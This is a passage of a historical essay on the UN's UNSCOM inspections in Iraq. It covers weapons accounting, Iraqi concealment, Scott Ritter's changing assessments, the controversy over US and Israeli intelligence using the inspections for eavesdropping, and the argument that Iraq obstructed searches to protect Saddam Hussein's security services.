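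UNSCOM built its model of a "concealment mechanism" from these cases. The model described an organisation, run from the top of the state, that moved and guarded whatever Iraq wanted to keep. By 1999 several informants had told UNSCOM that the president's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, chaired a small committee that directed the work, and that the Special Security Organization tracked the inspectors' movements. The clearest sign that the organisation had survived Kamel's defection came in November 1995, when a shipment of missile gyroscopes bound for Iraq was intercepted in Jordan. Iraq had said three months earlier that all such activity had ended. However, two Iraqi missile plants had signed the contracts in August 1994, so the shipment did not prove a new decision to cheat.

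### Counting what was left

UNSCOM's other line of argument came from arithmetic. Material balance accounting is bookkeeping for weapons. Inspectors add up everything a country made or bought, subtract everything it can show that it no longer has, and ask about the remainder:

*unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (used + lost + destroyed + handed over)*

The result is only as reliable as the evidence for each figure. The evidence for Iraq's imported Scuds was excellent. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and engine serial numbers for all 819. Iraq had documents for the missiles it had fired, outside sources confirmed many of the launches, and inspectors watched 48 missiles being destroyed. Iraq claimed to have destroyed the last 85 in secret, and in 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the wreckage and identified engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners said they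 were satisfied that 817 of the 819 were accounted for.

The mustard shells show how the method could fail. Iraq had filled thousands of 155-millimetre artillery shells with mustard, a blistering agent, and in 1991 it declared 12,634 of them. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 12,792, slightly more than that, so none seemed to be missing. In December 1995 Iraq found documents showing that it had owned about 13,500 before the war, which left some shells unaccounted for. UNSCOM attributed discrepancies of a few hundred across all types of munition to miscounts of large piles. It would not do the same for 550 mustard shells that Iraq said, without evidence, it had "lost" shortly after the war.

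Iraq argued that the missing shells did not matter because the mustard would have decayed long ago. UNSCOM then recovered about a dozen intact shells at a former storage site and tested the contents in April 1998. After seven years in the open, the mustard was 94 to 97 per cent pure, so 550 such shells would still have been usable weapons. But the shells were found lying among shrubs, which supported Iraq's long-standing claim that coalition bombing had scattered them. UNSCOM could not tell from a dozen shells whether the rest were buried nearby, destroyed by bombs or hidden in a warehouse.

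Secret destruction made such questions unanswerable for whole categories of equipment. Iraq said it had melted down 77 tonnes of missile engine parts and tools, and presented 91 ingots as proof. The ingots weighed 89 tonnes, but only 24 of them showed traces of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time. When the ingots and the items dug up at demolition sites did not account for everything Iraq had listed, it said it had thrown the rest into rivers. Inspectors searched the water in July 1998 and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq had declared. Inspectors could measure an ingot's weight and composition but could not identify the individual parts melted into it, so even an honest account of this kind could not have been proved.

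Inspectors sometimes found ways to check Iraq's claims without the missing records. Iraq had made 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 itself, including 157 filled with biological agents. For about 500, the fragments were too badly damaged to count. UNSCOM therefore asked about the parachute tail sections, which Iraq had imported. Each bomb needed one, so the number of tails would give the maximum number of bombs. Iraq supplied the information, though inspectors still had to check it in the field. Even a complete count of tails would not have shown how many bombs had carried biological agents.

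In July 1998, inspectors at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a 1980s document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials immediately took it from the chief inspector, but members of the team had noted some of the contents. The document showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, and any unused bombs might still have been in its stocks in 1991. UNSCOM said this invalidated the starting point of its accounting for Iraq's chemical weapons. However, an internal UNSCOM paper had concluded in January 1998 that no usable weapons could remain from the mid-1980s, given the quality of what Iraq was making then.

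### Searching the security services

Iraq refused to discuss concealment unless UNSCOM could prove that it was continuing. Interviews helped a little, although officials had coached many of the witnesses. UNSCOM's teams therefore began searching the headquarters, garages and archives of the organisations it suspected of moving weapons, and also the places where weapons might be.

In a typical search, analysts used documents, interviews, U-2 photographs and earlier findings to pick a site linked to hiding or transporting weapons. A team then arrived unannounced and demanded entry, which usually led to an argument at the gate. Meanwhile the U-2 photographed nearby compounds of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, and analysts looked for vehicles leaving in a hurry. UNSCOM also had Iraqi communications intercepted, the practice that caused the scandal of 1999.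 An inspection could yield evidence even if the team never got in, because Iraq's reaction would show which units moved things and where they went. In its final report, UNSCOM listed such movements among its results, without saying that it had set out to provoke them.

Iraq refused access several times during the first of these inspections, in March 1996. Two more inspections, in June and July, led to long standoffs. The U-2 recorded vehicles moving at security compounds next to presidential areas, and teams saw convoys again in 1997. When inspectors got inside, they regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped. In January 1998 Iraq stopped another concealment inspection after one day.

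In a talk soon after he resigned in 1998, summarised by the Washington Institute, Ritter said that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so information about a hiding place was soon out of date. A delayed search would find nothing, and Iraq would then cite the result as proof of its innocence. If he was right, the inspectors needed to move faster than their political superiors would usually allow.

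In September 1997 the searches produced a Special Security paper on biological activities, and in March 1998 they produced papers from 1993 about removing and safeguarding documents on banned missiles. Butler described the 1993 papers in UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) and argued that they showed a systematic effort rather than one man's private scheme. They were strong evidence against Iraq's claim that the government had stopped hiding things in 1991 and that Kamel had carried on alone, but they were five years old when UNSCOM found them.

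The best physical evidence of later concealment was chemical equipment. Iraq had removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, and it kept moving them between sites around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, months after Kamel's defection. But no concealment search uncovered a stock of weapons, and UNSCOM told the Council that the inspections had been inconclusive and had come at "a considerable political cost".

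### Iraq's reply and Ritter's change of mind

Al-Saadi answered UNSCOM on 2 June 1998, the day before its briefing. He said the concealment unit had claimed that Iraq was hiding up to 25 missiles, one or two launchers and perhaps an imported nuclear bomb. Inspectors pursuing this theory had searched ministries, farms, a church and a monastery and found nothing. He said the accounting for engines and launchers had meanwhile shown there was no secret missile force. He also objected that UNSCOM assumed every record still existed in Iraq and treated a failure to produce one as further concealment.

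This was a fair description of the problem. Inspectors could treat both a document and an empty filing cabinet as confirmation of concealment. If Iraq had burned its records in 1991, it had nothing to hand over that would satisfy UNSCOM. UNSCOM answered that Iraq had often said papers no longer existed, then produced them or been caught with them. It also gave the Council a list of documents that would help, including the minutes of Aziz's committee and the report of Iraq's own investigation into Kamel. It is hard to believe that such a bureaucratic government had none of these, but UNSCOM could not tell whether Iraq was withholding documents or no longer had them.

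Iraq also complained that Butler had refused to supply a finite list of questions that, once answered, would end the inquiry. Butler argued that Iraq would answer the listed questions and keep quiet about anything UNSCOM did not know to ask about. Since Kay's missions, Iraq had usually released information only after learning that inspectors already had it, which supported his argument. But without a list, Iraq could not tell what would end the inquiry, however much it disclosed.

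Ritter later came to accept most of Iraq's position. In his 1998 talk he said that UNSCOM had detailed information that Iraq was hiding the components of three nuclear weapons, complete except for their fissile cores. He also said UNSCOM believed that Iraq had five to twelve operational missiles, partly dismantled and dispersed. Two years later, in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) argued that the country had been disarmed in substance as early as 1997.

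He distinguished quantitative disarmament, which meant accounting for every last item, from qualitative disarmament, which meant eliminating any meaningful ability to make or use the weapons. Resolution 687 required the first, so UNSCOM had to try to prove that nothing remained. He argued that Iraq had met the second standard. Inspectors had destroyed its main plants, monitors had found no sign of new production, and they would recognise the distinctive arrangement of equipment that a chemical weapons factory needs. The few hundred missing mustard shells had little military value, because a serious chemical bombardment takes thousands of rounds.

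Ritter also cast doubt on evidence he had once relied on. The nuclear story came from an Iraqi defector whose information about the security services had proved accurate. The defector had heard about the bomb at second hand, and described a fleet of 150 Mercedes trucks that carried nuclear material. UNSCOM and the IAEA decided in the summer of 1997 that there was no complete bomb, but they kept looking for components. They also checked the defector's very detailed report of a hiding place near Najaf and found it false. Inspectors had made another alarming discovery within the Special Security Organization, a unit called the Biological Activities Staff, but it was testing Saddam Hussein's food for poison. The paper that UNSCOM obtained in September 1997 may well be about this testing, although Ritter dates the discovery a year later.

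He acknowledged a weak point in his case. The argument depended on monitors staying in Iraq, because Iraq kept its scientists and much of its dual-use equipment. By the time he published it, the monitors had been gone for 18 months. He thought that was too short a time to rebuild a programme, but he could only infer this.

### What the Americans found after 2003

The US-led invasion of March 2003 allowed searches without Iraq's consent. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, became the CIA director's special adviser on the search for weapons. He recounts in *Finding the Truth* that the Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. It concluded that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction "was essentially destroyed in 1991", and that Saddam Hussein had wanted to recreate it once sanctions ended. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported only minor finds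 of actual weapons. Iraq had a limited number of missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

In a retrospective study of January 2006, the CIA judged that Iraq had given up large-scale concealment after Kamel's defection. The agency also wrote, as quoted in LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread*, that Iraq's "intransigence and deceptive practices" had deepened suspicions that it still had weapons programmes. Iraq kept moving chemical equipment around Baghdad until 1996, which suggests that the change was not immediate.

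These findings confirm much of what UNSCOM said about the early 1990s. Iraq decided at a high level to hide weapons, and it diverted missile parts from destruction, using the security services for both. Its officials were still giving false accounts in July 1998, when they conceded that they had misled UNSCOM for two years about the destruction of the engine parts. UNSCOM reasoned that people who were still lying must still have something to hide. They now appear to have lied mostly about things that no longer existed, to cover earlier lies or to avoid admitting which organisations had taken part. The convoys and emptied offices were not reliable evidence of hidden weapons either, because the services that protected the president had their own reasons to keep foreigners away from their vehicles and files.

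The missile count was much more informative than the behaviour of Iraqi guards, because it relied on a supplier's serial numbers and excavated engines. The count and the monitors' failure to find new production both suggested that Iraq had disarmed. Ekéus's June 1995 report was closer to the truth about missiles and chemical weapons than the suspicions of 1998, even though it relied on declarations that turned out to be false.

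UNSCOM could hardly have gone back to his standard after the farm, and its formal reports mostly kept to the careful and accurate claim that it could not verify what Iraq said. Ritter's statements in 1998 went further than that, as did American intelligence before the 2003 war. In Time's summary, the CIA explained its mistake by saying that Saddam Hussein used to lie about having the weapons, so the agency believed he still had them.

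## The case that the inspections served US intelligence

UNSCOM sent the Iraqi radio messages it intercepted to foreign intelligence agencies for decoding, and from March 1998 the United States decided how much of them UNSCOM would see. UNSCOM's chairmen knew about the intercepts but say they did not know that American technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. Iraq had been calling inspectors spies since the parking-lot standoff of 1991, but the details of both operations came out only between January and March 1999, after the inspectors had left.

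US officials admitted the radio intercepts within two days of the first reports and defended them as help that UNSCOM had requested. The account of the antennas, by contrast, comes from unnamed US government employees and from documents they described or supplied to a reporter, and the White House would not discuss it.

### Three days in January 1999

Barton Gellman of The Washington Post had learned much of the story by the autumn of 1998. In October the paper reported that the United States had watched and listened during UNSCOM's concealment searches, an operation code-named Shake the Tree. The Post left out the technical details, which US officials said would damage national security if published.

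Gellman's Post article of 6 January 1999, reprinted in The Irish Times as *UNSCOM colluded with US*, reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, believed he had convincing evidence against the inspectors. Unnamed confidants of Annan said that UNSCOM had helped the United States listen to some of Baghdad's most sensitive communications, and that Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. One adviser objected that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member-states". *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) gave a similar account in the Boston Globe the same day. Most of Lynch's sources were also anonymous, but Ritter and Ekéus spoke on the record.

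On 6 January US officials conceded that the United States had received some intelligence through the inspections. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game* quotes the front page of the next day's New York Times, in which US officials said that American spies had "worked undercover on teams" of inspectors. On 8 January the Washington Post published the fullest account of the radio intercepts, Lippman and Gellman's (1999) *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. By then officials had disclosed many of the details they had asked the Post to withhold, to rebut the charge that Washington had misused UNSCOM. Klevnas forwarded the article to fellow campaigners against the sanctions in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, with a covering note that highlighted the claim that much of the interception fell within UNSCOM's mandate.

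### Scanners in backpacks

Ritter had the idea of listening to the security services. On a trip to Israel in 1995 he asked Israeli intelligence for portable recorders and commercial scanners that covered all frequencies. Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions", which began in January 1996. At first, officials told Time, inspectors carried the equipment around the country in backpacks. They mapped the frequencies that the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard used, and recorded their traffic. They also recorded the traffic of the president's office and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with UNSCOM.

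Time reported that Israel had supplied the scanners, while Lynch's sources said the United States had. UNSCOM could not decode the encrypted recordings itself, so it had them hand-delivered to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States. According to Lippman and Gellman, Unit 8200, Israel's decoding service, returned complete transcripts.

The recordings contained warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were on their way, and instructions to hide banned material. Decoding them took too long to help a team waiting at a gate, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked. Lynch's sources described faster monitoring, in which inspectors at the Baghdad headquarters listened to radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Both accounts could be true if some of the traffic was not encrypted.

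There is no serious doubt that UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi radio traffic. The Clinton administration confirmed it, Ritter described it, and Ekéus told Lynch that UN inspectors had run and controlled the system, although he would not explain how it worked. In September 1996 Ekéus gave CIA director John Deutch a memo, quoted by Gellman, complaining that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January but "the commission has been denied access to the data collected by these missions".

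The memo supports Ekéus's claim that he ordered the missions for UNSCOM's own purposes, since he was pressing for the results. But it also shows that a year and a half before the United States took over the equipment, US agencies were already withholding what UN inspectors had gathered. Ritter told Lynch that the team learned "a hell of a lot" about presidential security and that "we would dump it" if it concerned Saddam Hussein's personal safety. Ritter is the only source for the dumping, which would have offered Iraq little protection because the foreign agencies that decoded the recordings could keep whatever UNSCOM threw away.

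Ekéus said that UNSCOM's inspectors had signed a contract not to reveal their findings to their governments. Butler did not think inspectors kept to this once they went home. In *Richard Butler*, a 1999 interview with the US television series Frontline, he said that inspectors of any nationality would "of course" have briefed the governments that sent them.

Ekéus told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, that the troops who moved the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so spying on one activity could lead to charges of spying on the other. He said he had briefed members of the Security Council on this risk in early 1997. If so, some governments on the Council knew about the problem two years before the newspapers did.

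### The NSA takes over

Officials told Time that by the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared what would happen if Iraqis searched an inspector and found a recorder. British analysts were also tired of working through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of it useless. In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic devices, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the US government, took charge of the material they collected.

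The devices tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. They sent the signals through a satellite link in a nearby country to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decoding and translation. UNSCOM no longer received complete transcripts. The NSA returned partial ones, which Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see. Officials admitted that Washington kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government, but said this material had proved of little use for that purpose.

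Accounts disagree about who installed the devices. Time's sources said that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had entered Baghdad posing as UNSCOM staff and hidden the devices in ordinary-looking objects. Tim Weiner of The New York Times, quoted from a Calcutta newspaper in Sabrang's *Voices in the wilderness* (1999), described a single spy who arrived as a weapons inspector and left the system behind. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), in the Village Voice, notes how little the published versions agreed. It suggests that the Special Collection Service, a joint CIA and NSA unit, may have been responsible, but relies on anonymous sources and inference. US officials have admitted the NSA's takeover, but only unnamed sources have described how many people installed the system and which agency sent them.

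The reason for the change is also in dispute. US officials said that automatic devices removed the danger to inspectors. Ritter told Lynch that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping UNSCOM so that it could control the intelligence alone. "They bullied their way in and took it over," he said. According to Ritter, the Americans took control in April, had largely automated the system by July, and had not once briefed UNSCOM by the time he resigned in August.

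US officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, because of his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. The cutoff explains why he heard nothing and makes him a poor witness to what Butler and Duelfer received.

Ritter told Vest and Madsen that the Americans wanted a foreigner to operate the equipment in Baghdad, but only one with a US security clearance. He said Britain withdrew its staff when Washington would not explain how it would use the data. UNSCOM then asked Australia for a specialist, who arrived in July 1998. A few weeks later, the specialist told Ritter that he was collecting a very large amount of data and getting no feedback on whether any of it was useful. He said that in his experience this was a massive intelligence operation, which did not match what UNSCOM was supposed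 to be doing.

This is a secondhand account of one man's worries, but part of it fits what others found. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, reported that only a handful of Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the system. Their countries share clearances under a long-standing treaty on signals intelligence. Russia, France and China had no such access, although they sat on the Security Council, which UNSCOM served.

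Some UNSCOM officials came to believe that the NSA was delaying its translations to hide how well the system worked. In response, US officials arranged a visit to Fort Meade to show them the raw material. A visit could settle a question about particular recordings, but the commission still could not regularly check whether it was getting everything relevant to banned weapons. It also had no say in what the devices left out.

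### Israel's part

UNSCOM first turned to Israel for help with photographs. Ritter explains in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved* that he wanted to spend a couple of weeks going through whole rolls of U-2 film with American photo interpreters and questioning them. US officials told him this would take too many people, but Israel had trained interpreters who were willing to do it. By his account, UNSCOM approached Israel in October 1994, proposed sharing the film that December and started work in July 1995, a month before Hussein Kamel defected. Ekéus authorised the arrangement, and for each trip UNSCOM made a written request to the US government, which released the film.

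Both sides gained from the exchange. In Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), Gellman described how Ritter would show the Israelis a photograph of a building, and they might know who worked there or what cargo had gone in or out. In return, the Israelis saw American imagery. Late in 1995, an Israeli tip led UNSCOM to the Tigris near Baghdad, where divers brought up dozens of gyroscopes for long-range missiles. Ritter also hoped to let another shipment pass through Jordan and follow it into Iraq, but the CIA confiscated it, reportedly because it feared that Iraq would get the gyroscopes.

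Ritter, who had a personal stake in the matter, estimated that without Israel UNSCOM's supply of information "would have run dry by the end of 1995". The cooperation itself is well attested. Ritter described it at length, Butler confirmed that Israel had been helpful, and US officials acknowledged Israel's part in decoding the intercepts. Ekéus later devoted a chapter of his memoir to the cooperation, titled "Working with Israel".

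Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Ritter said that he and the Israelis both insisted on keeping the arrangement secret because of how Arab countries would react. Butler later refused to apologise for it. He argued that the Council had asked every UN member to assist UNSCOM, so Israel, like dozens of other countries, was obeying the law when it passed on what it knew about Iraqi missiles.

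Ritter also valued the Israeli link because it made UNSCOM less dependent on Washington. He thought this was why parts of the US intelligence community turned against him. The FBI opened an espionage investigation into contacts that he said Butler had approved and the US government knew about. He claimed that American suspicions about Israel were the real reason his team was withdrawn from Iraq in January 1998. No other witness supports that claim, and Iraq had publicly blocked the team at the time.

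### Antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported a separate operation in the Post. He wrote that for three years US intelligence services had placed agents and espionage equipment in the inspection teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. He attributed the story to "U.S. government employees and documents describing the classified operation", according to his opening sentence as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

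The opportunity arose because UNSCOM wanted live pictures from the video cameras it used for long-term monitoring. The cameras ran on batteries and recorded on tape, so staff had to drive to each one from time to time to change both. The United States offered to build a chain of radio relays that would carry the signal to the commission's headquarters in Baghdad, and American technicians installed it in 1996.

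According to Gellman, the technicians who built and maintained the relays were covert intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the equipment that could pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured forces in the field. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, citing the Post, adds that at least two other technicians lent to run the cameras were CIA employees. US intelligence kept the results and UNSCOM received nothing. The operation began in 1996, so it did not depend on the NSA taking over the radio intercepts in March 1998.

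Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, identified two critical differences between the antennas and the radio intercepts. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and their purpose had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. Gellman called the relays a Trojan horse, and a betrayal from UNSCOM's point of view. The equipment was part of UNSCOM's camera monitoring of declared sites, the work Iraq had least reason to fear because it was separate from the searches of palaces and barracks.

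The evidence for the microwave intercepts is weaker than for the radio intercepts. Gellman's account is much better than a rumour, since he had documents and several official sources and repeated the story on camera, but those sources remained anonymous. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, citing intelligence considerations. The White House spokesman David Leavy did say that "everything that the United States did was to support UNSCOM" in breaking Iraq's concealment. If Gellman's account is right, that statement was false.

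Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about the antennas. Butler said it would have been wrong "if that happened". Ekéus told Frontline, without any such condition, that the people who ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment" and that he hoped nobody would repeat it. He had no first-hand knowledge, but he had dealt with US intelligence for six years as chairman and evidently found the account credible.

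Ritter told a story that may concern the same operation. He said he once came across activity that he suspected Americans were carrying out for their own government, and raised it with Duelfer. By his account, Duelfer said he could not talk about it and advised Ritter to "stop digging", or Ritter would have a problem with the FBI. Frontline gives no reply from Duelfer. If Ritter's account is accurate, a senior American at UNSCOM knew of something he would not tell a colleague. But Ritter did not identify the activity, and nothing shows that it was the antennas.

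### CIA officers on the inspection teams

*CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999), a New York Times article published in February, summarised the proofs of Ritter's book *Endgame*. Ritter wrote that CIA staff had joined the inspection teams from the spring of 1992, and that a senior officer, whom he gave the pseudonym Moe Dobbs, had helped him plan some of the largest inspections. He said Dobbs's men drove vehicles, organised supplies and ran communications.

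US officials had already acknowledged that the CIA assisted the inspections and provided specialists for the teams. Claims about the scale and early date of its involvement rest mainly on Ritter, who did not document all of his conclusions. He told Frontline that Ekéus knew who Dobbs worked for but that they did not discuss it. In January, officials had insisted to Lippman and Gellman that no American on the teams reported to Washington outside UNSCOM channels. That is difficult to reconcile with other unnamed officials' accounts of spies entering Iraq posing as inspectors.

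The most serious suspicion was that the CIA had arranged for an inspection in June 1996 to coincide with a coup attempt by Iraqi dissidents. Nine CIA paramilitary officers were on the inspection team, which tried to inspect Special Republican Guard compounds, and some of the plotters came from the units it wanted to inspect. Ritter wondered about the timing, but he conceded that there was "no proof of Dobbs' involvement", only a set of coincidences.

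Journalists Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, whose book Vest and Madsen cite, reported that the CIA did back that coup from Amman and that Iraqi counterintelligence had identified most of the plotters in advance. Iraq therefore had good reason to think the CIA was trying to overthrow its president while CIA officers were at the gates of his guards' barracks. This does not show that the inspectors took part, and UNSCOM had its own reasons for searching the compounds.

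### The denials and the charge of a leak

Butler made the most sweeping denial, telling reporters on 6 January, "We have never conducted spying for anybody" (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). He told Gellman he had always insisted that assistance be strictly related to disarmament and had never approved anything that would serve another state's own purposes. He told Frontline he had turned down some proposals, from Ritter and others, because they might come close to a line UNSCOM should not cross. On whether others had used the inspections behind his back, he said, "I can't know what I don't know."

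Most of what Butler said could be true even if everything US officials admitted was also true. He could have approved the intercepts for a proper purpose without knowing or intending that Washington would keep some of the intelligence. His statement to Lynch is harder to defend. He called it "completely false" that he had handed such a function to the Americans to operate within UNSCOM, but two days later US officials confirmed that the United States had taken control of the operation, with Butler as one of the two people at UNSCOM who saw any of the results.

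The administration argued that any extra intelligence was a byproduct. Inspectors looking for weapons had to penetrate the units that hid them, and those units also protected Saddam Hussein, using the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, said that the United States had at no time worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Leavy went further in March, saying that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change. A senior intelligence official asked Time whether agencies that happened to pick up something interesting were supposed to "put our fingers in our ears".

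The overlap was real, and Butler, Ritter and Ekéus all described it, although they disagreed about much else. It explains why anyone listening for weapons would also hear about Saddam Hussein's security, but not why the NSA alone chose the frequencies or why UNSCOM's chairman received partial transcripts. Rubin's statement concerned only the purpose of the collection and left open what Washington did with the results. Officials conceded to Time that the devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, which became an issue after the air strikes of December 1998.

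US officials also attacked the source of the story, suspecting that people around Annan had leaked it to get rid of Butler, whose confrontational methods Annan disliked and whom Russia and China wanted to remove. Rubin blamed "those on the 38th floor", where Annan had his office. Porter Goss, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, saw an effort to "gut UNSCOM" and replace it with something weaker. A source with access to Annan's staff told Lippman and Goshko that Annan's team did want Butler out but could not say so openly for fear of a breach with Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief* reports that the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, suggested the Post's article had justified his government's distrust of Butler.

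Annan's spokesman, Fred Eckhard, denied all of this the same day, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Eckhard said that Annan had "no evidence of any kind", only rumours, and was not pressing Butler to resign. He added that Annan did not oversee UNSCOM and had learned of the allegations from journalists' inquiries some weeks earlier, and that Butler had categorically denied them when Annan asked.

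Gellman's own article supports the suspicion of a leak. Some of Annan's advisers acknowledged to Gellman that Annan was sharing his concerns more widely to put pressure on Butler. Another said that Annan would like the news media to report the matter and "let the chips fall where they may". Annan's staff may also have done more than take journalists' calls. A commenter on the blog Emptywheel quotes William Arkin, an independent American defence analyst, as disclosing that Annan's office hired him in 1998 to look into the allegations.

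The leak probably came from people close to Annan, and their hostility to Butler is a reason to distrust their most damaging judgement, that UNSCOM had violated its mandate. But it does not cast doubt on the facts that US officials confirmed on 7 January. Those officials wanted to present the operation as legitimate help, yet they described an arrangement in which Washington controlled the devices and the transcripts.

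### A commission that borrowed its intelligence

UNSCOM had no spy service of its own, and its defenders argued that it could not have done its job without intelligence officers. Ritter had just left active service as a US Marine intelligence officer when he joined in September 1991, as he told Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), and his first task was to help set up the unit that assessed photographs. He joked that the United Nations had no photographic interpretation centre to telephone. Duelfer told Crossette that UNSCOM asked governments for translators or weapons specialists and did not care which department they came from, because "the Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts".

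At the UN's briefing on 6 January, a correspondent asked whether Ritter's regular meetings with Israeli and American intelligence agents had compromised the commission's neutrality. Eckhard said no, because the Council had asked all states to help, and added that UNSCOM had consulted several governments' intelligence agencies (United Nations, 1999). Given Iraq's record of concealment, this is a strong answer to the complaint that inspectors dealt with spies at all.

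Critics objected to how much control the United States had over the eavesdropping. By the summer of 1998 it supplied the listening devices, chose what they recorded, decoded the results and decided who at UNSCOM could read them. The Pentagon had also paid Ritter throughout his time at UNSCOM. He told Frontline that in the end "UNSCOM wasn't in control of anything", an exaggeration, since most inspections did not involve eavesdropping. Butler objected that Ritter spoke as if his part of the work were the whole of it. Kay doubted Ritter's version of events and blamed Iraq for UNSCOM's troubles, but he still called the relationship with US intelligence "a bargain with the devil". He said that the longer it lasted, the more the intelligence agencies would use the access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

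Ritter argued that interception was lawful inspection work as long as the people doing it took orders only from UNSCOM's chairman and acted only on the commission's behalf. That is a sensible test. The scanner missions of 1996 and 1997 mostly meet it, because Ekéus approved them and inspectors carried them out, although US agencies withheld their share of the results. The 1998 system fails because the NSA ran it. The camera relays fail completely if Gellman's account is right, and the argument that UNSCOM had to borrow intelligence does not justify them, because nobody at the commission had asked for the antennas.

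Washington had a serious reason for not sharing the 1998 system more widely. If every Council member could read the intercepts, Iraq would soon know which channels to stop using. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that opening the system to the French, the Chinese and the Russians "would kill it". Commission officials told Crossette that someone, apparently the Russians, had passed Iraq advance warnings of inspections in the early years. Vest and Madsen also accused France and Russia of using inspectors as spies, but named no source.

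UNSCOM's earlier arrangement had reduced this risk. While Britain, Israel and the United States were all decoding recordings, the commission could compare their work, and when American agencies withheld their results in 1996, it could still get full transcripts from Israel. Once the NSA was the only supplier, Butler had no other source for the parts it left out.

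## The case that Iraq was protecting its ruler, not weapons

Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out of some buildings even after it had no weapons left to hide. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, argued in 2018 that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s to protect the organisations that kept Saddam Hussein alive and in power. UNSCOM wanted to search those organisations because they had hidden weapons from it in 1991. If Koblentz is right, the files and interviews that might have settled what happened to the weapons might also have helped someone kill Saddam.

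### The guards who hid the weapons

According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was using four security services for concealment: the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard, the Intelligence Service and the General Security Directorate. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group described what the first three had done.

| Service | Protecting Saddam Hussein | Dealing with inspectors |
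|---|---|---|
| Special Security Organization | Guarded the president and his palaces, and watched the elite army units for disloyalty | Passed orders to the units that were hiding weapons, and warned sites of coming searches |
| Special Republican Guard | Protected the regime by force | Hid missiles, uranium-enrichment equipment and documents in the early 1990s |
| Intelligence Service | Hunted foreign spies | Bugged inspectors' hotel rooms, intercepted their calls and tried to recruit them |

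The overlap came partly from Hussein Kamel's career. Saddam Hussein made him director of the Special Security Organization in 1983, then overseer of the Republican Guard, and only later put him in charge of the weapons industry. In 1991 Kamel and the president's son Qusay used these services to hide weapons from UNSCOM. Helfont (2023) adds in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Saddam trusted the Special Security Organization more than any other agency. Its main job was to spy on other spies and on members of the ruling Baath Party to prevent a coup.

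The papers from the chicken farm show how closely the two jobs were connected. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the chief of staff of the Special Republican Guard, Colonel Walid, kept them in a safe house near the Republican Palace in Baghdad. When Kamel fled in August 1995, Walid's superiors told him to take the papers out of the city and burn them. His men had spent nearly two days burning them, and had destroyed about a quarter, when someone thought of blaming Kamel instead. The head of the Special Security Organization's Republican Guard directorate had the rest delivered to Kamel's farm at night. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them.

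UNSCOM was therefore right to doubt Iraq's story about the farm. But to learn the true story, it would have had to question a senior commander of the president's guard about his orders, safe houses and convoys. Helfont describes this as the general problem after Iraq had given up its weapons. Inspectors who had been deceived wanted a full account of the deception before they would believe anything else, and Iraq could give one only by exposing its main defence against coups to people who worked with American intelligence.

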